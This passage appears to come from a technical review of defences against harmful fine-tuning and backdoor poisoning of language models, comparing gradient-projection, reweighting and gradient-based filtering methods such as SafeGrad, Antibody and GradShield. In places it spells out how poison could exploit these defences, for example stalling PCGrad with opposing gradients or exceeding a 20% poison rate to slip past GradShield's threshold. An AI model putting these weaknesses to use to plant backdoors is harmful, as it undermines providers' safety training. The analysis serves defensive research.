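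After ten steps, the asymmetric run also looks the safest of the three when tested without the trigger. A two-parameter model can't predict how large this effect would be in a real network, which has many other directions available, but it does show that slower progress on one step needn't mean slower learning over the whole run.

### What PCGrad's convergence guarantee covers

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two tasks whose losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. Let K be a bound on how fast the gradient of the combined loss can change. If the step size is at most 1/K, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the combined loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. The proof shows that each step with conflicting gradients reduces the combined loss by at least

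½η(1 − cos²φ)|g₁ + g₂|²,

which is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposite or already cancel.

If one of the tasks is poison, the combined loss includes the poison's loss. Under the guarantee, PCGrad will then find the same compromise between the legitimate task and the attack as plain training would.

The exception also lets an attacker stop training. If the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the poison gradient is (−0.5, 0), symmetric projection reduces both to zero, although their plain sum is (0.5, 0). An exactly opposing gradient of any length has this effect. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because random minibatches add noise, and they saw no such slowdown in their experiments. Asymmetric projection avoids the problem because it removes the opposing gradient and keeps the clean one.

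Neural network losses are not convex, and many runs have more than two tasks. For two non-convex tasks, the appendix shows that PCGrad either reaches a nearly flat point of the combined loss or stops where the gradients are opposite. For more than two convex tasks, the appendix assumes that the corrected gradient stays within 60 degrees of the original, which nobody can check before training. That proof also requires the corrected gradient to be no longer than the original, but in the two-vector example it is 50% longer. A smaller step size would fix the proof.

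A separate theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the combined loss more than a plain step does. The gradients must conflict strongly enough, the combined loss must curve sharply, and the step size must be at least 2/K. That is twice the largest step that the convergence result allows, so the two theorems never apply to the same step. The more the gradients differ in length, the less they need to conflict. If their lengths are equal, the cosine between them must be −1, but if the poison gradient is a tenth as long as the other, −0.2 is enough.

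### Rules that favour the weakest objective

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, leave the gradients' directions alone and adjust their sizes. GradNorm gives each loss a weight wᵢ and tunes the weights during training so that the weighted gradient lengths approach the targets

wᵢ|gᵢ| → Ḡ·rᵢ^α.

Here Ḡ is the average weighted length, and rᵢ is the fraction of objective i's initial loss that remains, divided by the average fraction across all objectives. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains that the aim is for the network to learn every task at an equal pace. The setting α controls how strongly GradNorm favours objectives that are behind.

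With α = 0, GradNorm equalises the gradient lengths, so a poison gradient a tenth as long as the clean one receives ten times the clean one's weight. A positive α also sets a longer target length for tasks that learn more slowly. If the clean task has lost half of its initial loss while the poison has lost none, α = 1 makes the poison's target length twice the clean task's. A positive α would therefore help an attacker more when the backdoor is hard to plant than when the model learns it quickly.

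The multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, goes further in protecting the worst-off objective. It considers every weighted average of the gradients, a set called their convex hull, and updates along the shortest vector in it:

minimise |Σ wᵢgᵢ|², with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, show that this is equivalent to choosing the direction that most improves whichever objective gains least. In the equal-length example, the weights are a half each and the update is (0.25, 0.433), in the same direction as the plain sum. If the poison gradient is a tenth as long, it gets about 95% of the weight and the update is (0.007, 0.082), with almost all of the movement towards the poison.

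This can happen without an attacker. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with 500 labels and two auxiliary objectives on unlabelled images. Adding MGDA lowered test accuracy from 67.05% to 49.27%, which they attribute to MGDA overlooking the main task. MGDA also stops when any weighted average of the gradients is zero. A contributor could therefore, in principle, halt everyone else's training by submitting examples that the model already fits perfectly, because their gradient is zero.

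Liu and colleagues' own method, conflict-averse gradient descent or CAGrad, limits how far the update can move from the average gradient g₀. It solves

maximise over d: minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and a very large c gives MGDA's direction. For any c below 1, the method provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. As with PCGrad, the average includes the loss on the malicious objective.

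The table compares the rules on the two versions of the example. The progress figures are for the short poison gradient, with each update scaled to length 1 to remove differences in step size. The most progress an update of that length could make on the poison is 0.1.

| Rule | Poison weight relative to task weight, equal lengths | The same, with poison a tenth as long | Progress on task | Progress on poison |
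|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric projection | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.042 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.042 |
| Symmetric PCGrad | 1 | 5.7 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 1 | 5.8 | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| MGDA | 1 | 17.5 | 0.08 | 0.082 |

The four rules, which are designed to help every objective, behave like the plain sum when the gradients have equal lengths. They favour the poison when its gradient is the shorter one, so they would help the defender early in training, when the poison gradient is probably longer, and the attacker once it has shrunk.

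Attackers have already borrowed from work on multi-task gradients. *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) treats clean and poisoned data as two tasks whose gradients conflict and differ in size. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses PCGrad to balance backdoors against ordinary accuracy in speech classifiers.

CAGrad could be made to favour the defender by centring its search on the trusted gradient. Liu and colleagues note that the centre, g₀, can be the gradient of any chosen main objective, but leave this possibility for future work. With the trusted gradient as g₀, the convergence result applies to the trusted loss alone, and the poison makes no first-order progress as long as c is at most |cos φ|. In the equal-length example with c = 0.5, the update is (0.75, 0.433), which gives progress of 0.75 on the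 task and 0 on the poison. At a cosine of −0.16, c would have to be 0.16 or less. Even then, the guarantee does not rule out a backdoor, as the two-parameter model shows.

### Three or more objectives

With several objectives, PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others one at a time, and a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose a second clean task has the gradient (−0.5, −0.866), which conflicts with both others. Correcting the poison gradient against the first task gives (0, 0.866). Correcting that against the second task gives (−0.375, 0.217), which conflicts with the first task again. Correcting in the opposite order gives (0, 0.433), which conflicts with the second task instead.

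PCGrad shuffles the order of the tasks at every step so that no task always comes last. On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a random order did significantly better than a fixed one. Liu and colleagues take this dependence on order as a sign that PCGrad's intuition, removing the conflicting part of each gradient, may not always be correct. They add that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

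A defender might have separate trusted gradients for refusals, factual accuracy and the customer's task. Correcting the upload's gradient against each in turn guarantees only that it won't conflict with the last one, so if the order is fixed, the most important should come last. Yu and colleagues describe continual learning methods that offer other remedies. One corrects against the average of the protected tasks' gradients, which takes little compute but can leave a conflict with one of them uncorrected. Another uses quadratic programming, a standard optimisation technique, to avoid conflict with all of them at once.

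### Whether the methods beat a weighted sum

Multi-task gradient methods need a separate gradient for each objective. In Yu and colleagues' supervised experiments, PCGrad took up to 12 hours and 10 GB of GPU memory, compared with 8 hours and 6 GB for ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether the extra time and memory bring any benefit, even when none of the tasks is malicious.

PCGrad and CAGrad originally showed large gains, especially in reinforcement learning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on simulated robot tasks, a single policy succeeded on 49% of trials across ten tasks with ordinary training, 72% with PCGrad and 83% with CAGrad. On fifty tasks, the success rates were 36%, 50% and 52%.

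Two papers challenged the comparison. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, trained on the plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning, and matched or outperformed specialised multi-task methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large-scale language and vision experiments and found that the specialised methods gave no improvement over what traditional optimisation could achieve. They also identified common training pitfalls that can lead to poor results, so a specialised method may look better than it is if its baseline was badly trained.

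Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialised methods act partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. Yu and colleagues had noticed something similar on NYUv2, an indoor-scene dataset, where PCGrad reduced the training losses about as fast as ordinary training but reached a lower validation loss on two of the three tasks. They concluded that PCGrad was regularising the model in supervised learning rather than speeding up optimisation, and that reinforcement learning might be different.

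Liu and colleagues' own results show how much the baseline's weights matter. They report the average percentage by which a shared model does worse than models trained separately on each task, so lower is better. The "learned weights" method sets each loss's weight from an estimate of how noisy the task is.

| Training method | NYUv2 | CityScapes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.59 | 22.60 |
| PCGrad, equal weights | 3.97 | 18.29 |
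| CAGrad (c = 0.4), equal weights | 0.20 | 11.64 |
| Learned weights only | 0.75 | 9.48 |
| PCGrad, learned weights | 1.04 | 7.26 |

On both datasets, changing the weights helped more than adding PCGrad did. Adding PCGrad to learned weights made the NYUv2 result slightly worse and the CityScapes result somewhat better. CAGrad did better than learned weights alone on NYUv2 but worse on CityScapes. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

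Researchers have continued to report gains. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) compared several optimisers on the same network and found the largest improvements with its own. That comparison ranks the specialised methods against one another but doesn't show whether any of them beats a carefully tuned weighted sum. Cai and colleagues obtained an improvement in language models by projecting gradients module by module, which suggests that whether specialised methods win may depend on the setting, perhaps particularly on whether the training is supervised or reinforcement learning.

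A defender's natural baseline is a fixed weighted sum of the trusted loss and the loss on the uploaded data. In the two-vector example, giving the trusted loss a weight of 1.5 produces the same update as asymmetric projection, without computing the two gradients separately. If a projection defence can't beat the best fixed weight, its success probably comes from the extra trusted data in the mixture.

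Choosing that weight is harder than it is in multi-task learning, where a researcher can try several values and measure the results on every task. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can tune the weight using only the trusted loss and the customer's task. Asymmetric projection avoids some of this guesswork by recalculating the weight at each step, adding just enough of the trusted gradient to cancel the conflict. If there is no conflict, the trusted weight stays at 1, however much poison the batch contains.

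## Removing the conflicting part of a language model's update

SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues released in August 2025, applies asymmetric projection to harmful fine-tuning.

### One training step

At each step, SafeGrad does the following:

1. It draws a batch of the customer's data and computes the user gradient, g_user.
2. It draws a batch of safety examples and computes the alignment gradient, g_align, which serves as the reference gradient.
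3. It takes the inner product of the two gradients.
4. If the inner product is negative, it removes the component of g_user that opposes g_align. Otherwise it leaves g_user alone.
5. It adds ρ times g_align and passes the sum to the optimiser. The default value of ρ is 1.

When the gradients conflict, the result is

g_user + (ρ + |cos φ|·|g_user|/|g_align|) g_align,

where φ is the angle between them. The weight on the alignment gradient therefore has a fixed part, ρ, and a part that projection adds only during a conflict.

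Yi and colleagues plot the cosine after projection, which stays at exactly zero throughout a run with 25% poisoned data. The formula guarantees this for the corrected gradient, but not for the step AdamW then takes.

SafeGrad computes the alignment gradient from the frozen-model KL loss. Yi and colleagues chose this loss because the original model's full set of probabilities carries more information than the wording of a single refusal. With it, 20 safety examples gave a harmful score of 3.5%, and 200 gave 3.9%. A loss based on refusals needed at least 100 examples to come close to these scores. The KL loss also limits SafeGrad to preserving the original model's behaviour, including any unsafe answers it already gave.

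### Results on harmful fine-tuning

The standard test used 1,000 user examples, 100 safety examples and a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Training ran for 1,000 steps, which is ten passes over the data in batches of ten. Yi and colleagues varied the poison rate from 5% to 25% and measured the harmful score on 1,000 prompts, using Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B as the classifier.

They compared SafeGrad with four other defences. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the user's data. Lisa alternates between training on the two datasets and penalises large changes to the weights. BESA attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples, and the provider adds that trigger to every prompt after deployment. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards. The table gives harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B-IT on film-review sentiment, with task accuracy averaged over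 the five poison rates.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 32.84 | 94.08 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 15.16 | 93.58 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 11.70 | 93.39 |
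| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

SafeGrad's harmful score barely changes as the poison rate rises, while the other defences' scores climb steeply. The small differences in SafeGrad's score may be noise, since a rate of 4% measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The tables don't give the original model's harmful score, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 4% comes from fine-tuning.

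The result held on two other models, with averages of 2.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also held on news classification (3.9%) and school mathematics (3.8%). On mathematics, SafeGrad reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for plain fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues don't explain the gain, which could come from the KL loss acting as a regulariser or from the model using less of its capacity to learn the poisoned data.

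SafeGrad used 27.71 GB-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.32 for plain fine-tuning. The frozen reference model accounts for most of the difference. A version that trains on refusals needs no reference model and used 14.43 GB-hours. A provider who trains an adapter could probably save some of the memory by switching the adapter off to run the original model, rather than loading a second copy.

### Which part does the work

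At a 20% poison rate, mixing in safety examples gives a harmful score of 32.7%, projection with refusals gives 11.7%, and projection with the KL loss gives 4.4%. The first drop can't be attributed to projection alone, because the first two methods also differ in other ways. The KL loss may explain the second drop.

SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 user examples, so the safety gradient has about a tenth of the user gradient's weight. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and, with ρ at 1, gives its average gradient the same weight as the user batch's. Even before projection, the safety data therefore has about ten times as much influence relative to the user data as it does in SafeInstr. If the safety batches also contain ten examples, SafeGrad uses each safety example about 100 times during training, compared with ten times for SafeInstr.

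A fairer comparison would be with the user loss plus ρ times the alignment loss. Yi and colleagues describe this sum as the usual approach, but none of their runs uses it with a separate safety batch and the same ρ. They also have no run that uses the KL loss without projection, or projection with ρ set to 0. The second drop is better evidence, because both versions use projection and only the loss differs.

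Projection may not matter much, because the conflict is small. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 with 25% poison. At that value, projection removes a component only 5% as long as the user gradient and leaves a gradient just 0.1% shorter than the original. If the user and alignment gradients have the same length and ρ is 1, the added alignment term contributes 20 times as much first-order progress on the alignment loss as projection does.

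But the two gradients probably differ in length. The alignment gradient comes from a KL term, so it is zero at the start of training and stays short while the model remains close to the original. If it is a hundredth as long as the user gradient, projection at a cosine of −0.05 adds 5 to the alignment gradient's weight, on top of the fixed weight ρ = 1. At that cosine, projection adds more weight than ρ whenever the alignment gradient is less than 5% as long as the user gradient. Yi and colleagues report only the cosines, which aren't enough to calculate how much weight projection adds.

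Removing such a small component could still protect the model, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose that one parameter, u, controls refusals and another, v, controls the customer's task. The user gradient is always (−1, −20), so training raises u a twentieth as fast as v. The alignment loss is ½u², which is lowest at u's original value of 0. Once u rises above zero, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.05.

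With a step size of 0.1 and no projection, u climbs towards 1, where the two gradients' effects on u cancel. With projection, u reaches 0.1 on the first step, before any conflict exists, and then shrinks back towards zero. Projection keeps more than 99% of the user gradient's length but removes all of the part that was damaging refusals. The example shows that projection can help even when the cosine between the gradients is small, but it doesn't show that projection is necessary, because a weighted sum with ρ at 10 would also hold u at 0.1.

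In practice, the alignment gradient is computed from a small batch, so it won't point exactly along the true safety gradient. If the cosine between them is 0.5, and the rest of the user gradient is perpendicular to both, projection removes only a quarter of the user gradient's harmful component. The added alignment term has a better chance of correcting what remains over many steps, because the errors differ from batch to batch.

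Changing ρ had little effect. When Yi and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Projection may already provide enough weight without ρ, or a fixed ρ of 0.5 may be enough without projection. Runs with ρ at 0 and runs without projection would distinguish these explanations.

At the lowest poison rate, 5%, projection has little room to help because mixing in safety examples alone gave a harmful score of 3.1%, slightly lower than SafeGrad's 3.3%. The case for projection therefore depends on the higher rates, where the difference in weighting between the two methods also has more harmful influence to correct.

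Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, added a KL penalty without projection to keep the model's predictions close to the original's during harmful fine-tuning. A weak penalty failed to preserve safety, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. Their penalty applied to answers in the training data, so it directly interfered with learning the customer's task. SafeGrad's penalty applies to separate safety examples, which may be why even a ρ of 100 lowered accuracy by only about one point. The failure in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty on safety data needs projection.

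### What the original tests leave out

Yi and colleagues took both the poisoned and the safety examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. Their test prompts also came from BeaverTails. The alignment gradient therefore came from questions much like those in the attack, which is close to the best case for the defence.

None of the SafeGrad experiments includes a backdoor, so the results don't show whether SafeGrad would stop one. A model could have a harmful score of 4% and still comply with harmful requests every time a secret phrase appears.

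The metrics also don't measure excessive refusal. A model that refused every request outside the customer's task could have a perfect harmful score and high accuracy on film reviews. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) measured refusals of safe prompts after fine-tuning with Lisa and two continual learning methods, DER and LwF. Models trained with Lisa or DER, which both use extra safety data, refused more safe prompts than models trained with LwF, which does not. SafeGrad also uses extra safety data, so its effect on refusals of safe prompts needs to be measured too.

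Projection may sometimes alter an honest customer's updates. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) found safety-degrading gradients on harmless mathematics data, consistent with the conflict on maths and code described earlier.

### Reruns by other researchers

In another test of SafeGrad, using different data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on news classification with 10% poison from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They then tested the model on three other sets, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The scores below are attack success rates according to Llama-Guard-3-8B.

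| Model | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 90.8 | 15.7 | 46.0 | 84.5 |
| Lisa | 79.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| SafeGrad | 87.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| PACT | 87.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

SafeGrad kept the model close to its original safety and raised task accuracy by 11 points. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on test prompts coming from the same collection as the poison. The large gap between SafeGrad and mixing in safety examples also reappeared, though there were again only a tenth as many safety examples as examples in the original dataset. PACT, Wang and colleagues' method, keeps the model's confidence close to the original only on a small set of tokens associated with refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". PACT did much better on HarmBench and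 slightly worse on StrongREJECT.

The least favourable results for SafeGrad come from Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*. They tested three models on the same three tasks as Yi and colleagues, with three random seeds for each setting. They first trained each model on 5,000 examples labelled safe, then fine-tuned it on the poisoned data for 20 passes. The next table gives harmful scores for Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews. The score before poisoned fine-tuning was 35.0%.

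| Poison rate | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Entesari and Fazlyab's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 37.7 | 31.1 |
| 10% | 43.7 | 39.3 | 32.5 |
| 25% | 51.6 | 41.5 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 54.6 | 44.5 | 34.0 |

SafeGrad helped at every poison rate, but its harmful score still rose steadily with the share of poisoned data. With half the data poisoned, SafeGrad prevented between 48% and 65% of the increase in harmful score caused by plain fine-tuning across the nine combinations of model and task, so the models still ended up less safe than they started.

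The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Yi and colleagues, because Entesari and Fazlyab used a classifier called Beaver-Dam-7B and counted a response as harmful if the probability for any category of harm exceeded 0.4. The classifier alone probably doesn't explain the weaker protection, because Wang and colleagues also used Beaver-Dam-7B to score SafeGrad and found its scores within about a point of the original model's on all three test sets.

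The starting models may explain more of it. The extra safety training reduced the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised the score from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If SafeGrad used those models as its frozen reference, its objective was to preserve behaviour that the classifier already labelled mostly unsafe. The runs also lasted twice as many passes as those of Yi and colleagues, so small errors in the projection could accumulate for longer.

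Entesari and Fazlyab's own method uses a closely related correction. It measures how much the loss on each safety example has risen since the start of fine-tuning, and limits a smooth upper bound on the fraction of examples whose loss has risen too much. If the first-order estimate of this bound after a step exceeds the limit, the method makes the smallest change to the update that brings the estimate down to the limit. Otherwise, it leaves the user gradient unchanged.

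When h is zero, the method is asymmetric projection. When h is negative, the model may take a conflicting step as long as it stays within the limit. When h is positive, the method must also repair damage from earlier steps, by an amount that depends on the size of the violation rather than on a fixed ρ. With the settings used, examples whose loss has not risen contribute nothing, so improvements on easy examples can't hide damage to others.

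This extra control lowered accuracy on mathematics. For Qwen-3.5-4B with 50% poison, SafeGrad had an accuracy of 54.2% and a harmful score of 49.5%, while Entesari and Fazlyab's method had an accuracy of 26.7% and a harmful score of 36.0%. The comparison may also favour their method, because they searched for good settings for it but took the baselines' settings from the original papers where they could. With a larger ρ, SafeGrad might have come closer to their method on safety.

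*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* further supports projection with a different method, which removes only the parts of task updates that conflict with a set of safety directions. The paper attributes the method's robustness to this selective removal. In its comparison, plain fine-tuning led to an attack success rate of 97.4%, while defences that repair a model after training reduced the rate to between 5.4% and 15.3%. The paper reports better safety for its own method than for any of these.

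### Weighting examples instead of projecting their average

*Antibody*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reduces the influence of harmful rows without testing whether the user and safety gradients conflict. For each training example, it compares how likely the model is to give the target answer y with how likely it is to give a standard refusal y_r:

score = log[π(y | x) / π(y_r | x)]

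Here x is the prompt and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. A safe model should assign a low score to a harmful question paired with a compliant answer. Antibody divides the scores by a temperature and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1 across the batch.

For example, suppose a batch has nine honest rows with a score of 2 and one harmful row with a score of −3. At a temperature of 1, Antibody gives the harmful row 0.07% of the total weight, compared with 10% in ordinary training. SafeGrad might do nothing about this row, because nine honest gradients can keep the batch average from conflicting with the safety gradient. Antibody avoids this dilution, but if every row in a batch is harmful and has a similar score, its softmax gives them all normal weights and the model learns from them as it would in ordinary training.

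The weights also depend on the model still recognising harmful requests during fine-tuning, so Antibody prepares the model before the customer's data arrives. It trains the model to give safe answers while reducing how much a small change in the parameters can lower the loss on harmful answers. This should make the gradients from harmful examples small when fine-tuning begins. Antibody also uses a loss that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step towards harmful behaviour, so that the weights stay reliable if some poisoned examples still affect the model.

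Antibody combines the first two objectives with a rule that closely resembles SafeGrad's update. When the gradient for safe answers conflicts with the gradient that reduces vulnerability to harmful training, Antibody adds slightly more of the second gradient than is needed to cancel the conflict. But the provider trusts both objectives at this stage, and fine-tuning itself uses only the example weights.

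In the default test, Llama-2-7B trained on 1,000 mathematics examples with 20% poison. Adding the parts of Antibody one at a time gave these results:

| Training method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment and fine-tuning | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With reduced vulnerability to harmful training | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With example weights as well | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With the extra refusal loss as well | 1.24 | 15.07 |

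The example weights cut the harmful score by about two thirds on a model that had already been specially prepared, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on an ordinary downloaded model. To use the full method, a provider has to control the earlier safety training and supply harmful answers for it, whereas SafeGrad can start from any model that is already reasonably safe.

Antibody's full method kept the harmful score between 0.95% and 1.29% at poison rates from 5% to 25% on the mathematics task. The score stayed below 10% when fine-tuning lasted 100 passes, but rose substantially at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the harmful score was 24.2%, worse than Lisa's 11.4%. These results don show whether Antibody or SafeGrad is the better defence, because SafeGrad's results come from a different model and classifier,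 and Antibody's main experiments don't include SafeGrad.

Antibody's scores also depend on refusal being the right alternative to the poisoned answer. For the backdoor that makes a model agree with a wrong guess about the capital of Peru, a refusal is unlikely with or without the trigger, so a poisoned row could also score high and the weight would provide little protection.

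## Filtering training examples by their gradients

Antibody gives suspicious examples less weight during training, whereas a filter removes them, usually before training begins. The filter computes a gradient for each example, reduces it to a score, and drops the examples whose scores cross a threshold. Because each example is scored separately, harmless examples can't mask a harmful one, as they can when gradients are averaged over a batch. However, the defender must run a backward pass on every example and loses any harmless ones that the filter flags.

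### Matching examples to harmful answers

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) scored examples in ordinary instruction data to find which ones weaken a model's refusals. They weren't trying to detect poisoning, but later researchers turned their score into a filter.

The score of an example z uses two reference gradients:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Here g_harm is the average gradient over ten harmful questions paired with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average over the same questions paired with refusals. He et al. compute every gradient over the first ten tokens of the response. They scale the gradients to equal norm because using the raw ones favoured short examples. A high score means a training step on z lowers the loss on harmful answers more than the loss on refusals.

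The subtraction matters because harmful answers and refusals share features such as grammatical English. Suppose that one parameter controls compliance and another controls fluency, with g_harm = (1, 3) and g_safe = (−1, 3). Two candidate examples have the gradients (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have an inner product of 3 with g_harm, so a score based on harmful answers alone can't separate them. Subtracting their inner products with g_safe, which are 3 and 1.8, gives final scores of 0 and 1.2, so the second example now ranks higher.

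To test the score, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset from which they had removed openly harmful content. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-3.5 gave the answer its highest harmfulness rating. The 100 top-scoring examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the top-scoring examples were lists or maths problems.

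The ranking failed without the refusal gradient. The 100 lowest-scoring examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the 100 highest-scoring examples. With the refusal gradient included, the lowest-scoring examples produced a low rate, as a filter needs, of only 3.8%. On a second dataset, Dolly, the full score was less reliable for low-scoring examples. The 100 lowest-scoring examples produced a rate of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

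To use the score, the defender must also know what kind of harm to look for. Ten answers about illegal activities were enough to find data that weakened refusals across many topics. But these answers, like a refusal reference, are little help against the capital-of-Peru backdoor.

### Scaling up to a million examples

A full gradient for each example takes too much memory in a large dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compress it by using the structure of a weight matrix's gradient. That gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, projects both vectors onto 32 random directions, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix. It then keeps only the strongest component of that matrix, a product of two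 vectors u and v, so each layer needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

Σ (u·u′)(v·v′),

summed over the layers. This is the inner product of the two compressed gradients.

Reddy and colleagues also stopped the backward pass after the last four transformer blocks. With these shortcuts, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They computed the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then compared each example with clusters of unsafe answers from another public collection and removed the 20% that matched the clusters most closely.

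They then fine-tuned four models on the remaining data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs, for different ways of removing 20% of the data.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random | Chosen by a language model | Harmful-minus-refusal score | SimpleLoRIF |
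|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF had the lowest rate on every model, and scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The improvement was smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points, against a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so these results concern ordinary data that happens to weaken safety. The models remained fairly easy to attack.

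SimpleLoRIF scores examples using only unsafe answers and does not subtract a refusal gradient. Its score may therefore respond to a question's topic, which a refusal and a compliant answer share. This seems to explain some of its deletions. It removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety training data, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography.

A separate test of SimpleLoRIF used insecure code. Models trained to write it can become harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues took two models trained this way and compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model,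 where 0.5 is chance. Because the gradients came from the damaged models, a defender can use the score to trace the cause after training but not to screen data beforehand, when neither the damaged model nor its answers are available.

### Predicting the first word of an answer

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm of a training example as how much safer the final model would be without it. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for each example, so *GradShield* uses a first-order estimate.

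They need a measure of safety that has a gradient. For a harmful prompt, they take

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure"),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Refusals tend to begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". If the optimiser turns an example's gradient into a step of −ηu, then S changes by about −η⟨u, ∇S⟩, so the example's score is

⟨u, ∇S⟩.

A positive score means the step makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I". Because S measures safety rather than loss, a positive score is the same as a gradient conflict with a refusal objective. Unlike plain cosines, using u also accounts for how the optimiser changes the gradient.

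The derivation averages this product over the whole training run and over many harmful prompts, but GradShield computes it once, on the original model with one prompt. One prompt seems to be enough, because its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others. The original model needs to refuse reliably, because the filter stopped working when Hu and colleagues computed the scores on a model that had already trained on harmful data.

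GradShield sets its threshold from the scores in the upload. If they look like a single bell curve, it removes rows more than two standard deviations above the mean. If two bell curves fit much better, it keeps roughly the lower group. Some alternative to the two-deviation rule is necessary when the poison rate is high. Suppose a share p of the rows all score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the poisoned rows exceed the threshold only if

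1 − p > 2√(p(1 − p)),

which requires p to be below 20%. Above that, the poison raises the mean and the spread so much that none of it stands out.

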